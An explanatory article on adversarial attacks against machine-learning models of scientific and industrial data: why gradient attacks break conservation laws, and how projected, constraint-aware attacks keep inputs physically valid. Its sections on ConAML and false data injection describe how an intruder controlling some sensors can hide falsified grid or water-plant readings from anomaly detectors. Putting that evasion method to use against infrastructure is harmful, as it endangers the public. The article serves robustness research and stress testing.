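# Adversarial attacks on scientific data: why standard algorithms break physical constraints and how modified attacks restore them

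## Adversarial attacks and the constraints on scientific inputs

An adversarial attack searches for a change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Computer-vision researchers developed the standard attacks on photographs, where almost any small change to the pixels produces another valid photograph. Scientific data must also satisfy physical constraints. For example, a light sensor cannot record a negative amount of light, and the currents at a junction in a power grid have to balance. An attack that violates these constraints can fool a model with data that no instrument could have produced, which makes it hard to tell whether the model would also fail on real data. Physicists and engineers have therefore modified the standard attacks to keep the altered data physically possible.

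### How an attack uses the gradient

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters $\theta$. It takes in a list of $n$ numbers $x$, called features (pixel brightnesses, particle momenta, meter readings), and computes one score per class. The softmax then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. Particle physicists use classifiers to sort events (recorded particle interactions or collisions) into signal and background.

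Training uses a measure of error called the loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is the input and $y$ is the correct class. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts to reduce the loss. An attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, whose entries are the rates at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes this gradient efficiently. The attacker needs either the model's parameters or a substitute model trained on similar data.

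Without a limit on the change, an attacker could simply replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. Attacks therefore limit the size of the perturbation $\delta$, which is the difference between the changed input and the original. This limit is called a norm budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three usual measures of size. The $L_0$ distance counts the altered features, $L_2$ is Euclidean length, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change in any single feature. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ lets each feature move by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, independently of the others, so the permitted inputs fill a box around the original.

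The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) goes straight to a corner of that box. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as if it were linear near $x$, in which case the most damaging move is to push every feature as far as the budget allows, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

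Tiny changes to many features can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. For a linear score with 10,000 features, weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, random changes typically shift the score by about 0.01 because they mostly cancel, while the FGSM step shifts it by 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the $L_\infty$ budget by the precision of the instrument. A camera that stores brightness in steps of 1/255 discards anything finer, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. That argument suits scientific data rather well, but using a single $\varepsilon$ for all features does not, because a momentum and an angle have different units and different errors.

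Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap by many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point with the nearest one in the allowed set. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each feature to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. In ordinary PGD, the projection returns the input to a box around the original, and that box is defined without reference to physical laws. But the formulation also works with other allowed sets, and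 much of the later work on scientific data consists of choosing a better one.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, whereas FGSM and PGD fix the maximum size of the perturbation and increase the loss as much as they can within it. For a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the sign of $f$ gives the class, and the shortest path to the flat boundary between the classes is the perpendicular step $r = -f(x)\,w/\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. For a real network, the algorithm approximates $f$ by a linear function at the current point, takes the corresponding step, and repeats until the class changes. The steps tend to end on the boundary, so the algorithm enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. Its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on the smaller image collections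 and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The oldest approach treats the attack as a minimisation problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which coined the term "adversarial examples", sought the smallest $r$ for which the model assigns $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class $l$ while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Since that problem is hard to solve directly, they minimised $c\lVert r\rVert + L(\theta, x+r, l)$ instead and searched for a suitable constant $c$. Carlini and Wagner minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\,g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the wrong class the attacker wants. They keep pixels in range by writing each one as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, then round to whole brightness levels. Image attacks therefore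 already respected constraints on range and data type. This approach is useful for scientific data because terms in the objective can be replaced or added. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025), for instance, measures the distance in units of experimental error.

### What a scientific input has to satisfy

The feasible set is the set of all inputs that satisfy the physical constraints of a problem. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combine it with the norm budget in one definition of the allowed perturbations:

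$$\{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \text{ satisfies } \Omega\}$$

$\Omega$ is the list of conditions that every real object of a given kind meets. Research on tables of loans, web addresses, network traffic and intensive-care patients sorts these conditions into four kinds: features that an attacker cannot change, upper and lower bounds, data types, and numerical relations between features. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) groups them more coarsely into mutability, structure and relations between features, and counts 13 studies that deal with all three. Scientific data need a longer list because measurements come with known errors, some inputs are whole functions, and scientists inspect datasets as well as single records.

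Limits on range and sign are the simplest constraints because one can check each feature separately. IceCube is a neutrino telescope with 5,160 light sensors in the Antarctic ice. One of its neural networks takes images of 60 by 500 pixels, where each pixel gives the light recorded by one sensor during 3.3 nanoseconds. A pixel with no light has a value of zero, and a negative value has no physical meaning. Yet standard attack algorithms produce negative values wherever they help change the network's output, as Flek and colleagues point out in their paper on MiniFool.

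Data types also constrain inputs. In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) attacked a network that identifies which kind of quark or gluon started a jet, a narrow spray of particles. A jet can contain five particle tracks or six, but not 5.01. They therefore exempted integer features from the FGSM step, along with placeholder values for missing measurements.

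Equations between features are harder to handle, since each number can look ordinary while the combination is impossible. Kirchhoff's current law requires the current flowing into a junction to equal the current flowing out. In an example from *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020), one meter sits on the incoming line and two sit on the branches, so the readings must obey $m_1 = m_2 + m_3$. The constraint residual, the amount by which an input fails such an equation, is $m_1 - m_2 - m_3$ in this case. Conservation of energy and momentum imposes similar equations in particle physics. When a Z boson decays into two quarks, their energies add up to the boson's energy, and their momenta add up to its momentum in each direction. Other equations hold by definition. The jet network of Stein and colleagues receives quantities for single tracks and also sums over those tracks. Their attack changed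 the two separately, so the sums no longer had to match, and they acknowledge that it does not fully account for correlations.

Neural operators are networks trained to map input functions, such as boundary or initial conditions, to the solution of a differential equation. If the input is the velocity of an incompressible fluid along the entire boundary of a full vessel, as much fluid must enter as leaves, or the equation has no solution for the network to approximate. Initial conditions must also fit the boundary conditions. For example, a metal rod whose ends sit in ice water should not start out with hot ends. *StablePDENet* (2026) accordingly restricts its attack on neural operators to a set defined by both physical admissibility and a perturbation budget.

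The uncertainty in feature $i$ can be expressed as $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of its expected measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a deviation of one $\sigma_i$ is common and a deviation of five is very rare. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, set $\sigma_i$ to a fixed fraction of the measured value and cap each change at a chosen number of $\sigma_i$. With a fraction of 5%, a jet momentum of 100 GeV (a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for momentum) would have a $\sigma$ of 5 GeV. Rescaling all features to the same spread before training, as is customary, does not make a single $\varepsilon$ equivalent to this cap, because the spread of jet momenta across a dataset is a different quantity from the error on any one of them.

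Finally, some constraints apply to the dataset as a whole, so no single input can violate them. An attack might raise every jet momentum in a dataset by half a $\sigma$. Each event would remain believable, but the marginal distribution of jet momentum (its distribution over the dataset, ignoring the other features) would shift visibly upward. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, note that particle physicists routinely compare such distributions, and the linear correlations between pairs of features, in simulated and real data. Those comparisons would catch a shift like this one.

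### Two reasons to attack a scientific model

Which of these constraints an attack should respect, and how strictly, depends on why anyone is running it.

One reason is security. Li and colleagues consider an intruder who has taken over some of the sensors in a power grid or a water plant. The intruder can read and alter those sensors' data but knows nothing of the other sensors, has no access to the model in the control centre, and must finish before the next round of measurements. A gateway discards any readings that break the system's error-checking rules. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* that installed detectors, as well as people, check power systems for anomalies. These conditions can make an attack much less effective. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*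 (2026) compares FGSM on image classifiers with FGSM on detectors of falsified grid data, and concludes that perturbations that work well on images may lose their effect on the grid. The threat extends to simulators, and *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies tampered inputs to networks that stand in for simulations of heat and coolant flow in nuclear systems.

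The other reason is stress testing, which involves no real attacker. Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions. The simulations contain small errors that nobody fully knows, and the attack stands in for them. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, imagine a demon that sits between a physical process and its observation and confuses the network as much as possible while staying hard to notice. They applied ten small FGSM steps to the particles in simulated jets, changing each momentum by at most about 1% and each angle by at most 0.01. This reduced the expected statistical significance of a discovery by about 30%. Bechtle and colleagues say that robustness to attack is generally not a security-critical concern in their field.

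"Physically valid" therefore has two meanings. For the intruder, an input is valid if it gets past the installed checks using only the compromised sensors. A meter can read double its real value if the neighbouring readings balance it, and the balance can be approximate because the checks tolerate some noise. For the stress tester, an input is valid if a real flaw in the simulation or detector could have produced it and the usual comparisons would have missed it. In the 2026 paper, Flek and colleagues set four requirements for this second kind of validity: the changes must stay within experimental uncertainty, leave the marginal distributions undistorted, have no preferred direction, and preserve correlations as far as anyone can practically check. The doubled meter reading clearly fails these requirements. A shift of a third of a $\sigma$ in every feature of a million events, up in some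 and down in others, could meet them, though an intruder with three meters could not produce it.

How strictly even the conservation laws apply depends on what the perturbation represents. A recorded collision rarely balances exactly, because detectors measure energies imperfectly and some particles escape undetected. A perturbation that represents detector error may therefore leave a small residual, but one that represents an error in the simulated collision itself should leave none.

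The consequences of using invalid inputs also differ. An intruder who sends impossible readings fails because the gateway discards them. In a stress test, an impossible input that fools the network counts as a success and inflates the estimate of the network's weakness. Nachman and Shimmin accept this and treat the damage as an upper bound, possibly a weak one, on what realistic errors could do. They add that if a network withstands the attack, it is reasonable to ignore simulation errors too intractable to model. This relies too heavily on FGSM, which finds the worst case in its box only when the loss behaves like that of a linear model. Stein and colleagues warn that on a curved loss surface, the FGSM step can produce a harmless input.

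## Why a standard gradient step leaves the physically allowed set

FGSM and PGD change each feature based on the slope of the model's loss with respect to that feature. The calculation doesn't include conservation laws or detector limits, so the changed input satisfies them only by chance. How likely this is depends on the shape of the constraint.

### Linear equations

A linear constraint has the form $a\cdot x=b$, where $a$ is a list with one coefficient per feature. If the original input satisfies it and the attack adds a step $d$, then

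$$a\cdot(x+d)=b+a\cdot d$$

The residual is $a\cdot d$, which is zero only when the step $d$ is perpendicular to $a$. Li and colleagues prove that the same condition holds for several equations at once.

FGSM almost never meets this condition. Suppose three electricity meters must satisfy Kirchhoff's law in the form $m_1=m_2+m_3$. FGSM moves each reading up or down by $\varepsilon$, so the residual $m_1-m_2-m_3$ becomes a sum of three terms, each $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. An odd number of such terms cannot sum to zero, so every step that moves all three meters violates the law, by either $\varepsilon$ or $3\varepsilon$. An even number can cancel, but with a hundred meters and random signs this happens only about 8% of the time.

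Using the raw gradient instead of its sign does not help. Li and colleagues give an example with two readings that must satisfy $2x+y=2$ and a loss of $2x^2+2y^2$. At the point (0.4, 1.2), the gradient is (1.6, 4.8). The gradient is at 45 degrees to the constraint line, so a step along it breaks the constraint. Moving along the line can still raise the loss, at about 70% of the rate along the gradient, so an attack that satisfies the constraint is slower but still possible.

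A flow field has to satisfy an equation of this kind everywhere. In an incompressible fluid, the divergence, which is the net outflow from a small region divided by the region's volume, must be zero. For example, water flows at 1 metre per second through a two-dimensional grid of square cells 1 centimetre wide, and an attack changes the speed through each cell wall by 1 millimetre per second, or 0.1% of the flow speed. If all four changes around a cell point outwards, the net outflow each second equals 40% of the cell's volume. If the signs are random, five cells in eight have a net gain or loss of fluid on average. On a grid twice as fine, the same $\varepsilon$ produces twice the divergence.

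One might hope that a model trained only on valid data would have a gradient that respects the constraint. In fact, such training leaves the gradient free to point away from it. Consider a classifier of meter readings whose score is

$$(m_2-4)+c\,(m_1-m_2-m_3)$$

and whose answer depends on whether the score is positive. On valid data the second bracket is always zero, so every value of $c$ gives the same answers and the same training loss. The data cannot determine $c$, and ordinary gradient descent leaves it at whatever value it had at the start. An attack can exploit it all the same, because the attack may make the second bracket non-zero.

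Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove something similar for small neural networks. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs. If all those inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. Suppose that there are $d$ features, that $\ell$ directions are perpendicular to the data, and that $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for a given input. Then the perpendicular part of the output's gradient has a length of at least

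$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the units are active and half the directions are perpendicular to the data, this minimum is about 0.35.

Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perpendicular perturbation can change the predicted class, provided that the perpendicular directions far outnumber the hidden units. The result suits highly redundant data better than data with a single conservation law ($\ell=1$), for which the guaranteed probability is only 6%. Starting training with smaller weights or penalizing large weights makes the network more robust in these directions.

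### Curved constraints

Many physical laws contain squares, products or sines, so the valid inputs form a curved surface. In units where the speed of light is 1, a particle's energy $E$, momentum $p$ and mass $m$ satisfy $E^2-p^2=m^2$. A massless particle with $E=5$ and momentum (3, 4, 0) satisfies this equation, because $25-9-16=0$.

Now let a sign step of 0.1 lower the energy and raise the two non-zero momentum components. The energy becomes 4.9 and the momentum (3.1, 4.1, 0), so

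$$E^2-p^2=24.01-26.42=-2.41$$

The squared mass is negative, which is impossible for a real particle. A particle's speed is $p/E$, so this one would travel about 5% faster than light. Measurement error could explain a slightly negative value in recorded data, but not in a dataset where the energy is calculated from the momentum.

Almost all of this violation comes from the direction of the step. For a constraint $g(x)=0$, a step $d$ from a valid point gives

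$$g(x+d)\approx\nabla g\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^\top(\nabla^2 g)\,d$$

where $\nabla g$ is the constraint's gradient and $\nabla^2 g$ is its matrix of second derivatives. In the example, the first term contributes −2.4 and the second −0.01. An attack could remove the first term by moving only along the tangent, the flat surface that touches the constraint at the current point. The second term would remain.

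If the energy stays at 5 while the momentum moves by 0.5 at right angles to itself, from (3, 4, 0) to (2.6, 4.3, 0), the squared momentum rises from 25 to 25.25 and the squared mass falls from 0 to −0.25. Taking ten steps of 0.05 instead, each at right angles to the current momentum, reduces the error to −0.025. The errors all have the same sign in this case, so they still accumulate over a long attack.

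The difference between flat and curved constraints can matter a great deal in power grids. Grid operators use redundant meter readings to estimate the grid's state (the voltage and phase angle at each junction), then discard readings that fit the estimate badly. In a common linear approximation, the readings are $z=Hs$ plus noise, where $s$ is the list of phase angles and $H$ is a fixed matrix. An intruder who adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any list $c$, makes them fit a different state, $s+c$, as well as they fit the real one.

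Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tried this on a simulated grid with 14 junctions. The mismatch between readings and estimate stayed at the noise level of 0.0039, changing by only about $10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. But the equations for alternating current contain products of voltages and sines and cosines of angles. Hoque and colleagues point out that an injection designed for the linear model will not generally pass a check based on these full equations. To leave no trace, an intruder has to solve them for a second possible state and inject the exact difference between the two sets of readings.

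### Why clipping repairs only ranges

Image attacks keep pixels in range, often by clipping them after each step. Clipping also fixes violations of sign and range in scientific data. If an attack lowers a light sensor's reading from zero to −0.2, clipping at zero restores a possible value.

Clipping treats each feature separately, though, so it cannot restore a relation between features. In the example of the massless particle, the values 4.9, 3.1 and 4.1 are all within range, so clipping leaves them unchanged and the squared mass stays negative. The range limits define a box aligned with the feature axes. An equation defines a surface that usually cuts through the box at an angle, and a point chosen at random in the box has zero probability of lying on that surface.

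Clipping can even break an equation that the attack preserved. Suppose one meter measures the current flowing into a junction and reads 5, two others measure the current flowing out and read 5 and 0, and the current can flow in only one direction. An attack that adds 0.3 to the second reading and subtracts 0.3 from the third keeps inflow equal to outflow but makes the third reading negative. Clipping resets the third reading to zero, which leaves 5 units flowing in and 5.3 flowing out.

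An input can be implausible even when every value is in range and no equation constrains the values. In the MiniFool paper, Flek and colleagues warn that adding range limits to a standard attack may not be enough. The smallest change that flips the classification might still move the input outside the physically allowed phase space, the set of value combinations that a real event could produce.

An image from the IceCube neutrino telescope has 30,000 pixels. Suppose that 20,000 of them are dark, and that FGSM raises half of the dark pixels by 0.1 photoelectrons (the unit of recorded light) and lowers the other half by the same amount. Clipping resets the lowered pixels to zero but does not change the raised ones, so the image gains 1,000 photoelectrons of light. For comparison, one of IceCube's candidate tau-neutrino events had about 6,000 recorded photons. The extra light is spread over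 sensors and times that had no recorded light, and some of it would arrive before the neutrino had interacted with the ice. Flek and colleagues avoid this in their attack by changing only pixels that recorded some light.

Clipping does not restore data types either. The attacked collider network receives flags that mark whether a particle is a photon, and a clipped flag can still equal 0.02.

### What a violation costs

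The most immediate problem is that an attack can have a high success rate without producing any usable examples. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ran PGD on 4,000 loan applications and 389 records of botnet traffic, the data that networks of hijacked computers send. PGD changed the model's decision for 22.2% of the loans and all of the botnet records, but none of the altered records satisfied the constraints. In the loan data, for example, the amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment, but PGD changed these numbers independently.

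Running a standard attack and discarding the invalid results can underestimate how vulnerable the model is. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) shows this by comparing PGD with an attack that takes the constraints into account during the search. Both had the same budget for the perturbation's Euclidean length, and an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model and satisfied the constraints.

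| Data | Valid successes, PGD | Valid successes, constraint-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| Network intrusion | 2.2% | 83.8% |
| Traffic of medical devices | 12.6% | 97.8% |
| Water treatment plant | 32.8% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution network | 1.0% | 25.6% |

Someone who filtered PGD's output on the loan data would have concluded that the model was safe, even though valid attacks existed for almost half of the inputs. The figures for the two water systems deserve some caution because Nishad and colleagues had no list of physical laws for those systems. They instead fitted a linear relation to normal readings and checked only that the altered readings did not exceed an upper limit, which is a weaker test than a conservation law.

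Violations also make an attack easy to detect. A program can find the particle with negative squared mass by squaring four numbers and subtracting. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studied data on network intrusions and phishing, and found that up to 82% of the examples from standard attacks broke rules that the real data obeyed. For example, traffic that uses the internet protocol UDP can't have the control flags of TCP, a different protocol. Enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy by up to 34%.

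Real checks allow for measurement noise, so they can still miss a small violation. If each of the three electricity meters has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the residual of unaltered readings has a standard deviation of about $1.7\sigma$. An FGSM step with $\varepsilon=\sigma$ shifts the residual by at most $3\sigma$, which is too little to justify an alarm.

Redundant readings make an attack much harder to hide. In their more realistic simulation of the 14-junction grid, Hoque and colleagues use 72 readings to estimate 27 unknowns, which leaves 45 independent ways for the readings to be inconsistent. The standard test adds up the squared mismatches, each divided by its expected variance. Without an attack, the total is about 45. The test raises an alarm at about 70, which noise alone exceeds only 1% of the time. If an attack moves all 72 readings by one $\sigma$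 each, with signs unrelated to the grid's equations, the expected total rises to about 90. The test would usually catch this attack, even though each change would look like ordinary noise.

### The worst-case argument

A cautious user might reply that none of this matters. An attack that may use impossible inputs as well as possible ones has more options, so it can only do more damage. Its result should then be a safe upper limit on what any valid attack could achieve. If $B$ is the set of inputs within the norm budget and $\Omega$ is the set of valid inputs, then

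$$\max_{x'\in B\cap\Omega}L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B}L(\theta,x',y)$$

Nachman and Shimmin reasoned in this way when they treated the damage from their attack on simulated jets as an upper bound. Hoque and colleagues likewise separate worst cases from feasible attacks. Using real recordings from a small grid, they altered the detector's inputs directly, in ways that no realistic manipulation of the grid could achieve. They measured the effect with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages over the types of attack and penalises both misses and false alarms. On unaltered inputs, the detector scored between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how they split the data. Its score fell to 0.67 under one such alteration and to 0.34 under a stronger one.

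The inequality is correct, so a model that gives the right answer for every input in the norm ball also does so for every valid input in the ball. But showing that a model is right for every input in the ball takes a mathematical proof. A failed PGD attack isn't enough, because PGD can miss inputs that would fool the model.

A successful unconstrained attack does not imply that a valid attack of the same size exists. Take the classifier of meter readings from above, with $c=10$ and valid readings of 8, 5 and 3, which give a score of 1. An FGSM step that lowers the first reading by $\varepsilon$ and raises the other two by the same amount changes the score by $-29\varepsilon$, so a step of 0.035 flips the answer. A valid attack must keep the balance, which reduces the score to $m_2-4$, so it has to lower the second reading by a full unit. The unconstrained attack therefore makes the classifier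 look almost thirty times more fragile than it is. It also moves the second reading in the wrong direction for a valid attack, which would mislead anyone deciding which sensor to protect.

How pessimistic the upper limit is in practice depends on how much freedom the physical law removes. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) measured this with six years of pedestrian counts from Melbourne. Their model estimates the number of people walking along every street, although only 1.18% of street segments have a counter. It also checks that people do not appear or vanish at junctions, except through building entrances, stations and car parks.

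With one falsified counter, the conservation law reduced the worst error an attacker could cause in the estimated flows by 54%. With a third of the counters falsified, it reduced that error by only 19%, presumably because an attacker with many counters can make the false numbers agree with each other. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the street network with one based on distance, the reduction fell to 9%. The benefit therefore came mainly from the conservation law, and much less from nearby counters giving similar numbers.

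The upper limit can also be too optimistic, because it covers only the inputs inside the ball. Rotating the massless particle and the rest of its collision by half a turn around the beam changes the particle's momentum from (3, 4, 0) to (−3, −4, 0), so one component moves by 6 and another by 8. Energy and momentum still balance, and the event is just as likely as before if the beams have no preferred orientation. A network that withstands every change of 0.1 might still misclassify the rotated event. Similarly, the intruder in the linear grid model can add $Hc$ without changing the mismatch, however large $c$ is.

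Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training a model on invalid attacks protects it against valid ones. They trained detectors on PGD examples and then attacked them with methods that respect the constraints. For botnet traffic, the original detector failed against every valid attack, while the retrained one withstood them all, even though none of the PGD examples were valid. For Windows malware, retraining on PGD examples raised accuracy against working variants of the malware only from 76.25% to 76.83%, and using four times as many examples made no difference. Retraining on working variants raised it to 95.24%.

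Dyrmishi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In the botnet data, PGD and the valid attack moved the inputs in nearly the same direction, and both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one port. In the malware data, the directions had little in common, and the valid changes were much larger. They averaged 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless program, compared with 0.02 times for PGD.

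The malware detector was a random forest, which has no usable gradient, so the PGD examples came from a substitute neural network. Poor transfer between the two models might account for part of the failure. But Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, and retraining on its examples slightly lowered the accuracy. This happened even with the version of the search whose examples all satisfied the listed feature constraints.

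## Projections, penalties and repair for equations between features

An attack can keep an equation between features satisfied by removing the part of each step that would violate it. For linear equations, this takes one matrix multiplication, and the equations hold exactly. Nonlinear equations are harder to satisfy, so attacks either penalize violations and recompute some features from others, or do not use gradients.

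### Projecting a step onto linear equations

Write the equations as $Ax=b$, with one row of $A$ per equation and no redundant rows. As before, a step $d$ must satisfy $Ad=0$ to keep a valid input valid. The natural replacement for the gradient $g$ is the valid step nearest to it. The difference between the two must be perpendicular to every valid direction, which makes it a combination of the rows of $A$, so $g-d=A^\top\lambda$ for some list of numbers $\lambda$. Multiplying by $A$ gives $Ag=AA^\top\lambda$, because $Ad=0$. Solving for $\lambda$ and substituting gives

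$$d=Pg,\qquad P=I-A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}A$$

The projector $P$ depends only on the equations, so an attack can compute it once and use it at every step. To first order, a projected step never lowers the loss, because $g\cdot Pg$ equals the squared length of $Pg$.

Take the earlier example from Li and colleagues, the constraint $2x+y=2$ at the point (0.4, 1.2), but assume this time that the gradient is (1, 1). Then $A=(2,\,1)$, $AA^\top=5$ and $Ag=3$, so

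$$Pg=(1,\,1)-\tfrac35\,(2,\,1)=(-0.2,\;0.4)$$

The gradient points toward a higher $x$, but the projected step lowers $x$, because raising it by one unit would require lowering $y$ by two, which would lower the loss overall. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, the raw step (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss by about 0.2 and leaves a residual of 0.3. The projected step, scaled up to (−0.05, 0.1), leaves no residual but raises the loss by only 0.05, so about three quarters of the raw step's gain came from breaking the equation.

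Taking the sign of each component after the projection would undo the projection. The signs of (−0.2, 0.4) are −1 and 1, and a step in that direction lowers $2x+y$ by 1 per unit of step size. An attack should therefore rescale the projected step as a whole.

When the budget limits the largest change in any feature, a rescaled projected step can gain less than the best valid step. Suppose three meters obey $m_1=m_2+m_3$ and the gradient is (0, 3, 1). The projected step, scaled to the budget, is $(0.8,\,1,\,-0.2)\,\varepsilon$ and gains $2.8\,\varepsilon$. The step $(1,\,1,\,0)\,\varepsilon$ is also valid and gains $3\,\varepsilon$. Finding the best valid step means solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, which takes longer than a matrix multiplication. The difference in gain rarely matters much when the attack takes many small steps.

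The same projector works on flow fields. If $A$ computes the net outflow from every cell of a grid, $P$ removes the part of a perturbation that creates or destroys fluid. Many fluid simulators already apply this projection at each time step by solving an equation for the pressure, so an attack could reuse their code.

### An intruder with some of the meters

ConAML more simply solves the equations for some features in terms of the rest, keeps the gradient entries of the independent features, and computes the changes in the dependent ones from the equations. The resulting step always satisfies $Ad=0$, but it is generally not the nearest valid step, and it can lower the loss instead of raising it. In the example with gradient (1, 1), keeping the entry for $y$ gives $(-0.5,\,1)$, which has the same direction as the projected step, but keeping the entry for $x$ gives $(1,\,-2)$, which lowers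 the loss. Row reduction, the textbook method for solving the equations, would keep $y$ here but would keep $x$ if the features were listed in the opposite order.

Li and colleagues reject projected gradient descent (PGD) because neural networks are not convex functions. This is a weak reason, since the projection depends only on the set of valid inputs, which is convex for linear constraints, and ordinary PGD attacks work well on non-convex networks.

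The rest of ConAML assumes that the intruder doesn't know the operator's model or the readings of the other sensors. The intruder has historical data from a similar system and knows the linear relations among the compromised sensors. The intruder trains a substitute model on the historical data. The algorithm then samples many plausible sets of the unknown readings from the same data and searches for one perturbation that fools the substitute model for most of these sets. The attack doesn't change the unknown readings, so the changes to the compromised readings must cancel out in the linear relations.

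Inequalities need an extra rule. If three meters measure the flow in a water main and two of its branches, the main must carry at least as much as the two branches combined. ConAML first tries an unrestricted gradient step. If the step breaks an inequality, the algorithm returns to the last valid point and treats that inequality as an equation for the next step, so the input moves parallel to the limit. Once it reaches a new valid point, it drops the equation and tries an unrestricted step again.

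Li and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated power grid with 39 junctions and 46 power-flow readings. The intruder had already injected false readings that passed the grid's consistency check, and wanted to hide them from a neural network trained to spot such injections. The neural network had an accuracy of 98.3% before the attack. The grid's layout imposes eight independent equations on the readings, so an intruder who controls 10 meters can change their readings in at least two independent directions while still satisfying the equations, and one who controls 15 meters can do so in at least seven.

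They also attacked a detector for a small working water-treatment plant, where the intruder controlled two, five or seven flow meters. The detector's accuracy had been 97.2%. The table shows the percentage of false readings each detector still caught.

| What the intruder knows | Grid: 10, 13, 15 meters | Water: 2, 5, 7 meters |
|---|---|---|
| The model and all readings | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| All readings | 21.1, 48.9, 30.0 | 0, 53.2, 89.3 |
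| The model and own readings | 0, 5.4, 8.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Own readings only | 14.4, 4.3, 28.1 | 1.3, 2.3, 1.1 |

Surprisingly, an intruder who lacked the model usually did better when also lacking the other readings. This is probably because the algorithm then looks for a perturbation that works across many sampled situations, and such a perturbation depends less on the peculiarities of the substitute model. The least informed intruder's attacks on the grid took 130 to 210 milliseconds, well within the two to four seconds between rounds of measurement in a traditional control system.

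The grid results hold only for the linear approximation of the power-flow equations, which has the limits described earlier. The water results are limited because Li and colleagues made the anomalies by adding random noise to normal records, even though the plant's dataset also contains staged attacks. Such noise may well be easier to hide from a detector than sabotage.

### Why the order of projection and clipping matters

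Most attacks have to satisfy range limits as well as equations, and clipping to those limits after a projection can break the equations, as it did with the meter readings earlier. Suppose that two fractions must add up to 1 and cannot be negative. From (0.05, 0.95), the step (−0.1, +0.1) keeps the sum at 1 and leads to (−0.05, 1.05). Clipping at zero then gives (0, 1.05), which adds up to 1.05.

Alternating the two operations repairs this. Projecting (0, 1.05) back onto the line subtracts 0.025 from each fraction and gives (−0.025, 1.025). Clipping then gives (0, 1.025), which halves the error. Each further round halves it again, and after ten more it is below 0.00003. The sequence approaches (0, 1), which satisfies both conditions.

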